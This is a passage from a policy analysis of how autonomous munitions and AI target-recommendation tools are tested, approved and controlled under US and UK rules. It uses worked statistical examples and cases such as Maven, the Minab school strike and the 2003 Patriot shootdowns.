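The American explainability requirement covers "technologies and data sources", but it does not clearly cover individual decisions. An engineer might be able to explain how a weapon's classifier learned and where its recordings came from, but not why the weapon attacked a particular ferry. The British ministry relies on testing where it cannot get such an explanation. It also warns that AI may make errors even in the conditions it was designed for, so a British team that promised an error-free munition would contradict the ministry's policy.

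### Why learned software is hard to test

In conventional software, engineers can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and test that code. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that with machine learning, engineers often lose this link at the most detailed level. For example, no line of a classifier corresponds to the requirement "do not attack civilian radars". The classifier consists largely of numbers set during training, so testers have to try cases and see what it does.

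Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Twenty types of radar, ten distances, ten kinds of weather, ten backgrounds of other signals and five levels of jamming make 100,000 combinations, not counting a damaged antenna or a radar that nobody has recorded. Civilian technology bought for military use has the same problem. The British rules require teams to identify how military conditions differ from those a civilian system was designed for, and to test how far its performance drops.

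A classifier can also pass tests for the wrong reason. Suppose engineers recorded all the military radars with one receiver and all the civilian ones with another. The classifier might learn to recognise the receivers' background noise instead of the radars, and would then score almost perfectly on any test that used the same recordings. The ministry warns that AI may rely on different features from those a person would notice. It requires separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification by a different team. It also recommends collecting the verification data separately where possible, which would expose the fault in this example if the new recordings were made with a third receiver.

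Enemies pose a different problem because they adapt to the weapon. After losing a few radars, they may change how the rest transmit, switch them on for only a few seconds at a time, or build decoys. A test programme can include the countermeasures that experts expect, but the enemy has reason to look for ones the experts missed.

### How much a clean record proves

Even without these difficulties, testers would need a large number of trials. If a munition's true failure rate is p and its trials are independent, the chance that n trials produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with no failures at 95 percent confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

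| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95 percent confidence | Average failures in 5,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 percent | 250 |
| 300 | 1 percent | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent | 0.5 |

After 300 trials without a failure, the munition's true failure rate might be zero, or it might be 1 percent, which would produce about 50 unintended engagements in 5,000 uses. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000, because the upper bound on the failure rate after one failure in n trials is about 4.7/n.

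The number of trials needed depends on how often the force expects to use the weapon. To show that a given number of uses would cause no more than one unintended engagement on average, testers need about three times as many trials, all without an unintended engagement. A stock of 200 munitions would require about 600 trials, a large but not unreasonable number, and a stock of 5,000 would require about 15,000.

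Programmes could seldom run that many tests with live flights alone. If each flight cost $50,000, a figure invented for illustration, 30,000 flights would cost $1.5 billion. Time is also short. The US Army's guidance of 1 October 2026 calls for faster fielding of autonomous "fires", the military term for weapons such as artillery and rockets, by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review. A programme that flew from that date until the end of fiscal year 2028 would need about 41 flights a day without a failure to reach 30,000.

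Armies have always bought missiles after far fewer test shots, but engineers usually know why a fuse or a rocket motor fails, and can examine the parts as well as count the failures. They know much less about why a classifier fails, so the number of failures in testing matters more.

### When trials do not resemble combat

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials fairly sample the conditions in which units will use the weapon. Suppose the munition made 290 of its 300 clean flights over a desert and ten along a coast. Its overall record supports a failure rate below 1 percent, but the ten coastal flights are compatible with a rate of up to 26 percent there. In a war fought entirely along coasts, 5,000 uses at that rate would produce about 1,300 unintended engagements.

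Trials may also be less independent than they look. Testers might play 30,000 recorded signals to the classifier, 600 from each of 50 transmitters. If the classifier identifies either all of a transmitter's recordings correctly or none of them, testers learn no more from 600 recordings than from one. The test then has only 50 independent trials, and a perfect score is evidence only that the failure rate is below 6 percent.

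The UK Ministry of Defence suggests that the data may need extra examples of rare transmitter types so that a model learns to recognise them. This is sensible for training, but if testers use the same mix of signals, the error rate they measure will not be the rate a unit should expect. They would need to weight each type by how often it appears where the force plans to fight.

No weighting of test results can account for an enemy's choices. A signal that fools the classifier might occur by chance in only one encounter out of 10,000, but an enemy who has learned to reproduce it can fool the classifier every time. That enemy might place a cheap decoy beside a hospital to draw the munition there. Testers can hire specialists to search for such signals, and engineers can fix the faults they find. But if the specialists find nothing, testers still can't calculate a failure rate, because the signals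 tried were not a random sample of those an enemy might use.

### Whether "sufficient confidence" has a number

The U.S. Department of Defense uses the phrase "sufficient confidence" at least six times in the directive without quantifying it. The phrase applies to three claims: that a weapon works as anticipated, that its developers have minimised the probability and consequences of failures, and that it will still avoid unintended engagements after its design or surroundings change. A programme could have good evidence for the first two claims and almost none for the third.

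The directive treats "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" as a research goal and sets no deadline for establishing them. They are among the research priorities whose setting the under secretary for research and engineering oversees. Neither list of approval requirements mentions the thresholds, so a weapon could pass both approvals without anyone checking it against a threshold. The department may have set figures in internal or classified standards, but the directive does not require the department to publish them or the approving officials to use them.

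The Senate committee's defence bill would specify criteria for verification, validation, testing and evaluation, Liang reported. Criteria in law would be harder to relax than a policy, but they could be just as vague if Congress used words such as "rigorous" instead of numbers.

The senior officials could set a threshold for each weapon that states the maximum error rate, the conditions and the confidence level. For the munition, the threshold might be 95 percent confidence that it will attack a civilian transmitter on fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights along a busy coast. Testers would then need about 3,000 trials in such conditions without an attack on a civilian transmitter. If a programme had only 300, the officials could still approve the munition, but they would know that its true error rate might be ten times the limit.

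### Simulation and American test rules

The directive requires realistic testing regardless of how the department buys a weapon or whether the chief operational tester oversees it. Testers must examine cyber vulnerabilities and "unanticipated emergent behavior", which could include several munitions reacting to one another. For weapons with AI, they must also confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". That phrase limits the test, because a munition could meet every requirement and still attack a ferry if none of the requirements covered ferries. The chief digital and AI officer is responsible for issuing guidance on how to test AI in these weapons.

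When software changes after the main operational tests, the U.S. Department of Defense wants testers to use automated tools, including modelling and simulation, whenever feasible. Simulation is the obvious way to run 30,000 trials, but 30,000 simulated trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is low in the simulator. If the simulator models radar reflections off the sea incorrectly, every trial contains the same error.

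Testers can reduce this risk by flying a few hundred of the simulated missions and comparing the results. If the munition behaves in the air as it did in the simulator, including in the missions where it came close to a mistake, testers can place more trust in the remaining simulated results. The British rules similarly require a team that tests a system outside its final operating environment to analyse and mitigate the differences.

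GAO also made 13 recommendations for improving the Pentagon's general test policies. These include involving testers when a programme plans how it will buy a weapon, testing in repeated rounds, and using "digital twins", virtual copies of a real system. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Earlier and more frequent tests would help engineers find a fault like the two receivers before they build the whole weapon around it, but someone would still have to decide how reliable the finished weapon must be.

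### When retraining calls for new tests

Suppose the munition has completed 3,000 trials without a failure when the enemy introduces a new radar. Engineers add recordings of the radar's signals to the training data and retrain the classifier. Strictly speaking, the new version has completed no trials, because retraining can change how it treats every signal. It may lose an ability the old version had, a problem engineers call "catastrophic forgetting".

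The UK Ministry of Defence therefore requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, including regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has got worse. For example, engineers might play 10,000 stored signals to both versions of the classifier and find that they classify 40 differently. The new version classifies 36 of these correctly, but the other four come from a ferry's radar, which the weapon would ignore with the old version and attack with the new one. The new version is more accurate overall but more dangerous to ferries, so a rule that required new flights only when average accuracy fell would not require them here.

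Testing under the American rules could miss it too. The directive requires "appropriate" testing of changes made after the main operational tests, to ensure that critical safety features have not deteriorated. It also sets more specific triggers for retesting, based on the weapon's "operating states" and a matrix that describes how it moves between them. A new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change to the matrix may require new operational trials of the whole weapon.

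These triggers suit conventional software better than a retrained classifier. The munition's states might be searching, attacking and aborting. Both the old and new versions move from searching to attacking when they recognise a military radar, so retraining changes neither the states nor the permitted moves between them, even though the new version now misidentifies the ferry as a warship. Unless the department reads the matrix as including the probability of each move, a programme could argue that only the general duty of "appropriate" testing applies.

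A clearer rule would base the tests on what engineers changed and what the comparison found. The table gives one possible version of such a rule for the munition.

| Change | Repeat on stored signals | New flights |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more recordings of known radars | Full comparison of the old and new versions | If the new version would attack any civilian transmitter that the old one ignored |
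| Retraining to recognise a new enemy radar | Full comparison | Against the new radar and the civilian transmitters most like it |
| Retraining for a different coast | Full comparison, plus fresh recordings from that coast | Along that coast |
| A lower cut-off score for attack | Both error rates | Near civilian transmitters |
| A new receiver or processor with the same classifier | All signals, played through the new hardware | A sample of earlier flights |

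The change in the last row involves no retraining, but the classifier may behave differently if the new receiver distorts signals differently. The British ministry lists new processors among the substantial changes that require a team to demonstrate performance again. In the United States, some of these changes may also require a new senior review, and whether they do is a separate decision from whether to test.

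Stored signals become a less reliable test of a classifier with repeated use. If engineers see which signals the classifier got wrong and retrain it until it gets them right, a perfect score shows only that it has learned those signals. Having a separate team hold the verification data slows this down. But even a pass or fail result gives the developers a little information, so the separate team needs new recordings after many updates.

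Frequent updates make full testing impossible. A classifier that engineers retrained every week would need 156,000 clean flights a year to support the same statistical claim for every version. Testers would have to check most updates with stored signals, simulation and a few flights, and officials should accept lower confidence in each version. Delaying an update for more tests can also be dangerous, because the update may correct a serious fault. If the fault affects only how the classifier identifies ferries, the force could keep the munition away from coasts while testers check the correction.

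Whichever rule a programme adopts, its staff have to know which test results belong to which version. The British Defence AI Centre's handbook provides templates for this. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes the handbook's "model cards" as living documents that record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and its "system cards" as doing the same for the wider system. A card that still reported the munition's 3,000 clean trials after the model was retrained would mislead anyone who relied on it.

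### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is supposed to check much of this work independently. It sets standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for the largest programmes and others it oversees, and directs further testing when a fielded weapon changes.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

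Sources differ on how large the office was beforehand. The same article gives 82 civilian staff, while a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126. The GAO table shows that the office has recovered some of its losses, growing from 30 posts in June 2025 to 45 in January 2026. The land warfare team recovered least, going from 19 posts to four and then five.

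The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some left the list because they had finished testing or the department had cancelled them, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Even so, there were almost four programmes for each civilian post in January 2026, compared with about three before the cuts.

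The office may be especially likely to miss new autonomous weapons. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" purchasing route, a fast track for new weapons, according to Military Times. Its staff warned auditors that the services could use such routes to avoid operational testing. They also reported a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, which testers would need to judge a munition that targets radars by their signals.

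The cuts also affected access to evidence. GAO found that halting a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and that the office lost secure workspace its staff needed to oversee classified programmes. GAO's auditors relied partly on interviews with staff who had an obvious interest in a larger office. The auditors reported a greater risk that weapons with undocumented faults would reach units, but did not identify any that had.

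Hegseth has defended the wider policy of moving faster: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops who wait years for a weapon are also at risk, the services have their own testers, and GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But the two risks are hard to separate when a weapon contains a classifier. If nobody tests the classifier near ferries before a unit receives the weapon, the unit may discover a fault in combat.

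The office's funding is uncertain. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported a cut of nearly 80 percent to its budget. Congress had not settled defence spending for fiscal year 2027 by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported a growing risk of a year-long continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually keeps spending near the previous year's level. The Pentagon expected to save $300 million a year on testing, which is less than 1 percent of the $53.6 billion it requested for its Drone Dominance initiative for 2027.

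More weapons with learned software would add to the office's work long after their first tests. Ten programmes that retrained their classifiers every week would produce 520 new versions a year. An office with 45 civilian posts could not examine them all closely, so in practice the services would decide which of their updates needed new test flights.

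## Decision-support and target recommendation tools

A classifier that distinguishes military radars from civilian ones performs much the same task in a munition as on a computer at headquarters. In the munition, it has to meet the US directive's requirements. At headquarters, it is usually part of a *decision-support system*, software that analyses information or recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces already use such systems to decide what to bomb, and the US weapon review does not cover these systems.

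### From sensor data to an attack

Militaries call the steps that lead to an attack the "kill chain". Satellites, drones and radio receivers collect data. Analysts or software pick out and identify objects in the data and compare them with existing intelligence about the place. Staff nominate some of the objects as targets and rank them. Lawyers and other specialists may check whether an attack would be lawful and who else it might hurt. Once a commander or another authorised officer approves a target, planners assign an aircraft and a weapon to it. After the attack, analysts assess the damage.

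Software can help with all these steps. An image-recognition program may only mark vehicles in a photograph. A ranking tool has more influence, because it affects which targets an officer sees first and which they never see. The officer can reject a bad recommendation, but is less likely to notice when the screen omits a fact, such as a school next to the target.

### Which documents cover these tools

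The Department of Defense directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous systems only if they are weapon systems. It uses the definition in the department's military dictionary, under which a weapon system includes the weapon and the related equipment, people and services it needs to be self-sufficient. That definition plainly covers a gun's fire-control computer, but it is harder to apply to a headquarters program that recommends targets to many units, since their weapons would work without it.

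The exclusion does not depend on what the software does. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators and prioritising selected ones. If engineers built the ranking software into an armed drone's control station, it would probably be part of a semi-autonomous weapon. That weapon would be exempt from senior review, but the service would still have to test it realistically, train its operators, give them an understandable display and obtain a legal review. If they moved the same software to a server at headquarters, the directive would require none of these steps for the software.

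The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 covers these tools. Its examples of what is in scope include both object-recognition software for surveillance and AI in decision-support tools. It exempts common office software only where the risk from the resulting material is low, so an officer who used an office chatbot to rank targets could not rely on that exemption.

The ministry also recognises that errors in this kind of software may be subtle, because it produces information rather than movement, and that plausible but wrong output may mislead people. Where AI advises an operator, the ministry recommends, but does not require, that teams identify the other sources of information available, to show how much the AI influences the decision, and include that influence in the risk analysis. Teams must label AI systems and their products, so a British officer would know that AI had helped to produce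 a target list but might have nothing to check it against.

It is less clear who would have to approve such a tool in Britain. AI in "kinetic effects" merits special attention, but a team could argue that its software only produces a list and the bomb produces the effect. The main safeguard is the officer's check, so a team that assumed the officer would catch most errors could rate the remaining risk as moderate and keep the decision inside its own organisation.

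The Political Declaration and NATO's principles apply to military AI in general, so they cover targeting tools too. The declaration's measure on training people not to trust AI too readily is especially relevant to these tools.

### Other American rules

In the United States, some department-wide policies still apply to AI that the directive does not cover, including the 2020 ethical principles and the non-binding 2021 memo on responsible AI. KJZZ reported that six of the ten officials in the GAO's survey said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in operations. This suggests the teams were candid, but the survey does not show what they did about the risks.

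A newer Pentagon rule is compulsory, but it covers AI-assisted software development. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, requires human review when AI changes code that is critical to safety or security. Software teams must also record the models and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records would help an investigator find out how developers built a ranking tool, but the instruction doesn't require anyone to measure how often the tool recommends the wrong building.

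The presidential memorandum of June 2026 could fill more of the gap. In it, the White House gave the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the president's budget director 90 days to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. The policy should cover most targeting tools, because federal law counts systems for commanding and controlling military forces as national security systems. However, the memorandum does not mention targeting, and the White House asked for consistency with the rules for civilian agencies' AI "to the extent appropriate".

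The same memorandum immediately rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance, up to three months before the replacement was due. It also ordered standard methods for testing AI in national security within 120 days. According to Crowell & Moring, officials will review these methods before publication "where appropriate". Outsiders may therefore never see the methods that apply to targeting.

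Like the directive, Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone equipment distinguishes weapons from other equipment. Lawyers must review the weapons, but non-weapon systems such as passive sensors "will not face extensive review", according to ExecutiveGov's summary. Lighter review is reasonable for a microphone that detects the sound of propellers, but less reasonable for a sensor whose software classifies an approaching object as a drone or a light aircraft if a gun crew has no time to check.

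### Two hundred targets in 67 minutes

Suppose software at an air headquarters combines drone video, intercepted signals and intelligence records into a ranked list of 200 buildings and vehicles. An officer examines each target for 20 seconds and approves it, and aircraft then attack it with a guided bomb. The officer finishes the list in about 67 minutes.

Neither the software that recommends targets nor the bomb has to be an autonomous weapon, because the software cannot release a bomb and the bomb attacks only the target the officer approved. Under the directive, a bomb that homes in on a chosen target is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. The directive does not apply to bombs that an operator guides manually by laser. The officer counts as having selected every target under the directive, even after only a brief look.

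The example would be harder to classify if the officer approved the whole list with one click. Two hundred unrelated buildings are not a "specific target group" like a tank formation, but a service could argue that the officer had selected 200 individual targets at once. If the software instead treated a lack of response within 20 seconds as approval and sent each target to an armed drone that attacked it, no operator would have selected anything. The software and the drones together would be selecting and engaging targets on their own, so they would need senior review as an autonomous weapon, provided officials counted the software as part of the weapon system.

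The human role in the original example differs from that in the radar-hunting munition:

| | Ranked list and guided bombs | Example munition |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the individual target | The officer, from the software's list | The munition |
| What a person decides before the attack | Whether to approve each target | The area, the time and the class of target |
| Time a person spends on each target | 20 seconds | None before launch; an operator may abort while the link works |
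| Types of target | Anything the software can put on the list | Air-defence radars |
| US senior review | None | Before development and before fielding |

A person is closer to each decision in the first column, but that does not make the attacks more accurate. Suppose that 10 of the 200 recommendations are wrong and the officer approves every correct one. If the officer catches three of the ten mistakes, aircraft will attack seven wrong targets out of 197, or about 3.6 percent. The munition attacked a civilian transmitter in 2 percent of its trial flights, and the officer would have to catch at least seven of the ten mistakes to get below that rate. These figures are invented and the two kinds of error may differ in seriousness, but they show that having a person approve each target is not automatically safer than letting the munition attack without that approval.

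More time would help only if the officer had something to check. Twenty seconds is enough to read a label and look at a picture, but not to find a newer picture or call another analyst. If a proper check takes five minutes, one officer needs almost 17 hours for the list. Fifteen officers could finish it in the same 67 minutes, so a force can check carefully without losing speed if it assigns enough people.

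### Maven and the reported Israeli systems

The best-known American tool is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. The system now combines more than 150 data inputs to support targeting and command, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) cited a Washington Post report from March that the US military was using Maven to generate and prioritise targets in its war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that AI helped staff process information quickly but that humans made the final decisions about what to attack and when. Both accounts can be true, because software can propose a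 target that a person then approves. Cooper's statement did not cover how long people spent on each decision or how many recommendations they rejected.

The Pentagon plans to use more such software. In June 2026 it announced AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. NDTV reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described "an interoperable network of AI agents" that would keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. An agent is software that can carry out several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. One agent might find a target, another choose a weapon and a third draft the order, leaving a military officer to approve the finished plan. The officer would have to judge several linked choices at once, and if an early choice were wrong, the later ones could still look consistent with it.

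The most detailed claims about target recommendation come from Israel. In April 2024, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The two outlets also reported a known error rate of about 10 percent, which would mean roughly 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The same journalists had earlier reported on the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings as targets.

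The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders have not been able to test either account, and the error rate comes from anonymous testimony. Even a database like the one the military described would be a decision-support system if analysts used it to identify targets, so the disagreement is about how much the software inferred and how carefully people checked its output.

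### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The main evidence that AI contributed is a Bloomberg investigation, published in September and based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former US officials. Several other outlets have repeated its findings without independently confirming them, and the Pentagon has not published its own inquiry.

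The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound by around 2017 and a football field a year later. The Free Press Journal reported that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main database.

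According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Apparently nobody noticed that a record was out of date, and the staff and the company disagreed about who was supposed to.

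Time and staffing also mattered. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Staff had needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, but Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and no member of those teams reviewed the site before the attack.

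These accounts connect AI to the strike through people's reliance on it. They do not establish that Maven chose the school or was necessary for the strike, since the false record was years old and rushed staff working without Maven might also have used it. The New Indian Express similarly notes that the reporting does not show an AI system independently deciding to attack.

A review of Maven could have tested for this problem. A review of the missile would not have revealed it, because a Tomahawk can fly exactly where planners send it and still hit a school that they have mistaken for a barracks. To test Maven, reviewers might insert 100 outdated records into a list of 1,000 targets, ask staff how many they expect the software to flag, and then count how many it does. If staff expect 90 and the software flags 10, they are relying on it to catch errors that it mostly misses.

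After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. An unnamed person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. If so, better software can make strikes safer, and the military could have asked for these functions before the war. The person did not say how many anomalies the functions missed.

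### Whether to extend the reviews

Noah Tan, in Just Security, argues that the new directive should take account of AI in the steps that come before a weapon fires. In the war in Iran, he writes, AI is already automating or advising on some of these steps. He also cites "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for the use of AI to plan and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. He finds it unclear where such uses fall under the Pentagon's definitions. He does not set out a review procedure for these tools, but his argument can support one.

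The case for reviewing decision-support tools is that selecting the wrong target causes the same harm whether the mistake starts in a munition or on a server. A single tool can supply targets to hundreds of weapons, so a fault in it may cause more wrong attacks than a fault in any one weapon. If governments review only the weapon, developers have a reason to move target selection into separate software so they can present the weapon as an ordinary guided bomb.

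Defenders of the present boundary can answer that a person still decides, which is a good reason to treat the tools differently from autonomous weapons but not to leave them out of the directive altogether. The Department of Defense applies its ordinary requirements to semi-autonomous weapons even though a person selects their targets. Trials can measure how well people catch a tool's mistakes, as they can for operators who supervise a munition.

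Another reply is that other rules already cover the weapon and the strike. Lawyers have reviewed the bomb, commanders must obey the law of war, and staff can examine the risk to civilians at each site. But these checks do not always take place. In Minab, according to the officials, the civilian-harm teams did not look at the site. Even when the checks do take place, they consider one target at a time. An officer who rejects a bad recommendation prevents one mistaken attack, but may never learn that the tool makes the same mistake with every converted barracks.

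The practical objection is that two senior approvals for each of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects would mean over 600 decisions, many about software with no connection to an attack. Delaying software that catches errors people miss can also lead to deaths. Some targeting experts hope that automated checks against public maps will catch such errors, NDTV reported, and a slow review would delay those checks.

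The objection is a persuasive reason not to send every tool to the three senior officials, but a weaker reason not to extend the ordinary requirements to tools that nominate or rank specific targets for attack. Under those requirements, the services would have to test such a tool on realistic data, report its wrong recommendations and which of them users catch, and train users in what the tool does not check. The senior officials could review only tools that act when nobody responds or that produce recommendations faster than the assigned staff can examine them.

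Article 36 gives the states it binds another basis for reviewing these tools, because it covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A system that changes how a force chooses its targets could count as part of a method of warfare, even though a list of targets is not a weapon. On that reading, lawyers in Britain would have to ask whether officers using the tool could still take the precautions the law requires. The wording leaves this open, and a government could argue that the method is bombing, which is not new.

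Any extended rule would have to depend on how forces use a tool, not on why they bought it. A headquarters might buy a program to summarise intelligence reports and later ask it which ten buildings to strike first. A review held only at purchase would have tested the summaries but not the target recommendations, even though the software was the same.

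## Control in a specific engagement after approval

An approval covers a type of weapon, but a commander must decide on a single attack at a particular place and time. Officials who approve the example munition accept that it will sometimes attack the wrong transmitter, provided this is rare enough in the conditions they considered. The commander who launches it needs to know which transmitters are operating in the search box during that attack.

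A launch can be wrong even if officials were right to approve the weapon. Suppose a munition attacks civilian transmitters on 2 percent of its flights overall, but the search area for one launch contains one civilian radar and no enemy ones. Anything the munition attacks there will be the wrong target.

### From the approval to the launch

Paragraph 2.12 of the U.S. Department of Defense directive applies to combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run operations in a region or a field such as special operations. They must use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with the weapons' design, testing, operator training, doctrine and approval. They must also take appropriate care, obey the law of war and the rules of engagement, and include these weapons in mission planning.

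Combatant commanders seldom launch a munition themselves. Paragraph 1.2.b covers everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon. It requires appropriate care and compliance with the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement, but it does not mention the approval. If a captain carefully and lawfully fires the munition outside its approved conditions, they break this rule only if someone has already written those conditions into a safety rule or a rule of engagement. The directive's definition of safety rules is broad enough to include "do not launch within 20 km of a civil airport", but nobody has a specific duty to write such a rule.

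Rules of engagement are orders about when, where and against whom troops may use force. Targeting procedure adds checks on each planned attack. These checks work best when staff have a particular target to examine. For the example munition, staff have only an area and a class of target, so they can look for civilian radars in that area but cannot examine the radar the munition will attack.

| Mechanism | What it can enforce | What it leaves to the commander |
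|---|---|---|
| Combatant commander's duty | Use that matches the weapon's testing and approval | Passing the limits on to units, and judging how close a match is close enough |
| Rules of engagement | Bans on some targets, or higher permission for some areas | Whether the facts of this attack fit the rule |
| Targeting procedure | Checks on the area, nearby civilians and the choice of weapon | Weighing civilian harm against military gain |
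| Training | A certificate for every operator | Recognising a situation the course did not cover |
| Monitoring after fielding | New tests or a correction once the data reveal a change | Every launch before then |

The service that owns a weapon must monitor it for changes in design or surroundings that require more tests. The Pentagon's chief operational tester sets standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding. For weapons that go through the senior review, monitoring must also cover changes in "use", so it should detect when units move a munition from desert to town. Exempt weapons do not have this requirement, so their owners could monitor the surroundings without tracking how units use the weapon.

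The directive does not specify how often anyone must examine the data or what finding would lead to a weapon's suspension. Suppose units launch three munitions a day over towns, 10% of them attack a civilian transmitter, and the service examines the data every 30 days. The munitions would have attacked about nine civilian transmitters by the first examination.

### The munition over a town

Suppose the officials approved the munition for open desert. A year later, a brigade wants to use it against air defences in a town, where a civilian weather radar sends out pulses much like those of the enemy's radars. Nobody has modified the munition, so the rule on when modified versions need a new senior review does not clearly apply.

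The combatant commander's duty does apply. Launching over the town is inconsistent with the munition's approval and probably with its testing, so on a plain reading the commander must not allow it. But the commander's staff can prevent the launch only if they know that the approval is for desert and that the brigade's box covers a town. The directive does not require anyone to send the approval's conditions to the brigade, and it does not give an outside official any part in the decision to launch.

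The rules of engagement might not stop the launch either, because the intended targets are enemy radars. They would stop it if they banned the munition in populated areas or required someone to identify each target before an attack, which the munition's operator cannot do before launch.

The targeting staff have a better chance of preventing a strike on the weather radar. If they know it is there, they can redraw the box to leave it out. But they may see no need to, since the plan is to attack only military radars, unless they also know that the munition confuses the two kinds. If all the trials took place over desert, the testers may not have discovered this, in which case the operators' training would not cover it.

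The law of war requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify that their targets are military, regardless of what the approval covers. But the commander has to judge what is feasible in the time available.

One rule therefore prohibits the launch and several others might prevent it, but all of them depend on a person connecting the town, the weather radar and the limits of the approval. Engineers could load a map of approved areas into the munition so that it would not arm outside them. The directive does not require such a lock. It requires confidence that the munition will stay within limits consistent with the commander's intentions, and here the commander intends to search the town. A lock could also block a justified launch in an emergency, so a service might let a senior officer override it and record the reason.

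If the munition destroys the weather radar, perhaps nobody will know what happened. The operator's screen shows a hit on an air-defence radar, and the brigade counts a success. The town's weather service knows it has lost a radar but not which weapon hit it. To discover the mistake, someone would have to compare the point of impact with a map of civilian sites, and jamming may have stopped the munition from transmitting where it hit. The directive does not require anyone to tell the officials who approved the weapon, although a bill described by NOTUS would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress.

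### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. In April, another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

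Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the British Board of Inquiry had found that the battery that shot down the Tornado had followed its self-defence rules of engagement. It had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars much as the example munition does. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command's investigators also determined that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and that they found no negligence.

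The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered a coded signal from the battery, had failed. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, a power failure had also disabled the warning light, so the aircrew never knew. They were about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* lists the Board's other contributory factors, which include the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, firing doctrine, crew training, airspace control and "autonomous Patriot battery operation". Here "autonomous" probably means that the battery was working apart from the wider air-defence network, not that it was choosing targets without its crew.

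In the F/A-18 case, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Agreement among three groups is a strong check only if they work from separate information.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defence secretary, examined Patriot's performance throughout the campaign. Patriot was a substantial success as a missile defence. Its batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable. But the operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war the nine missiles came amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

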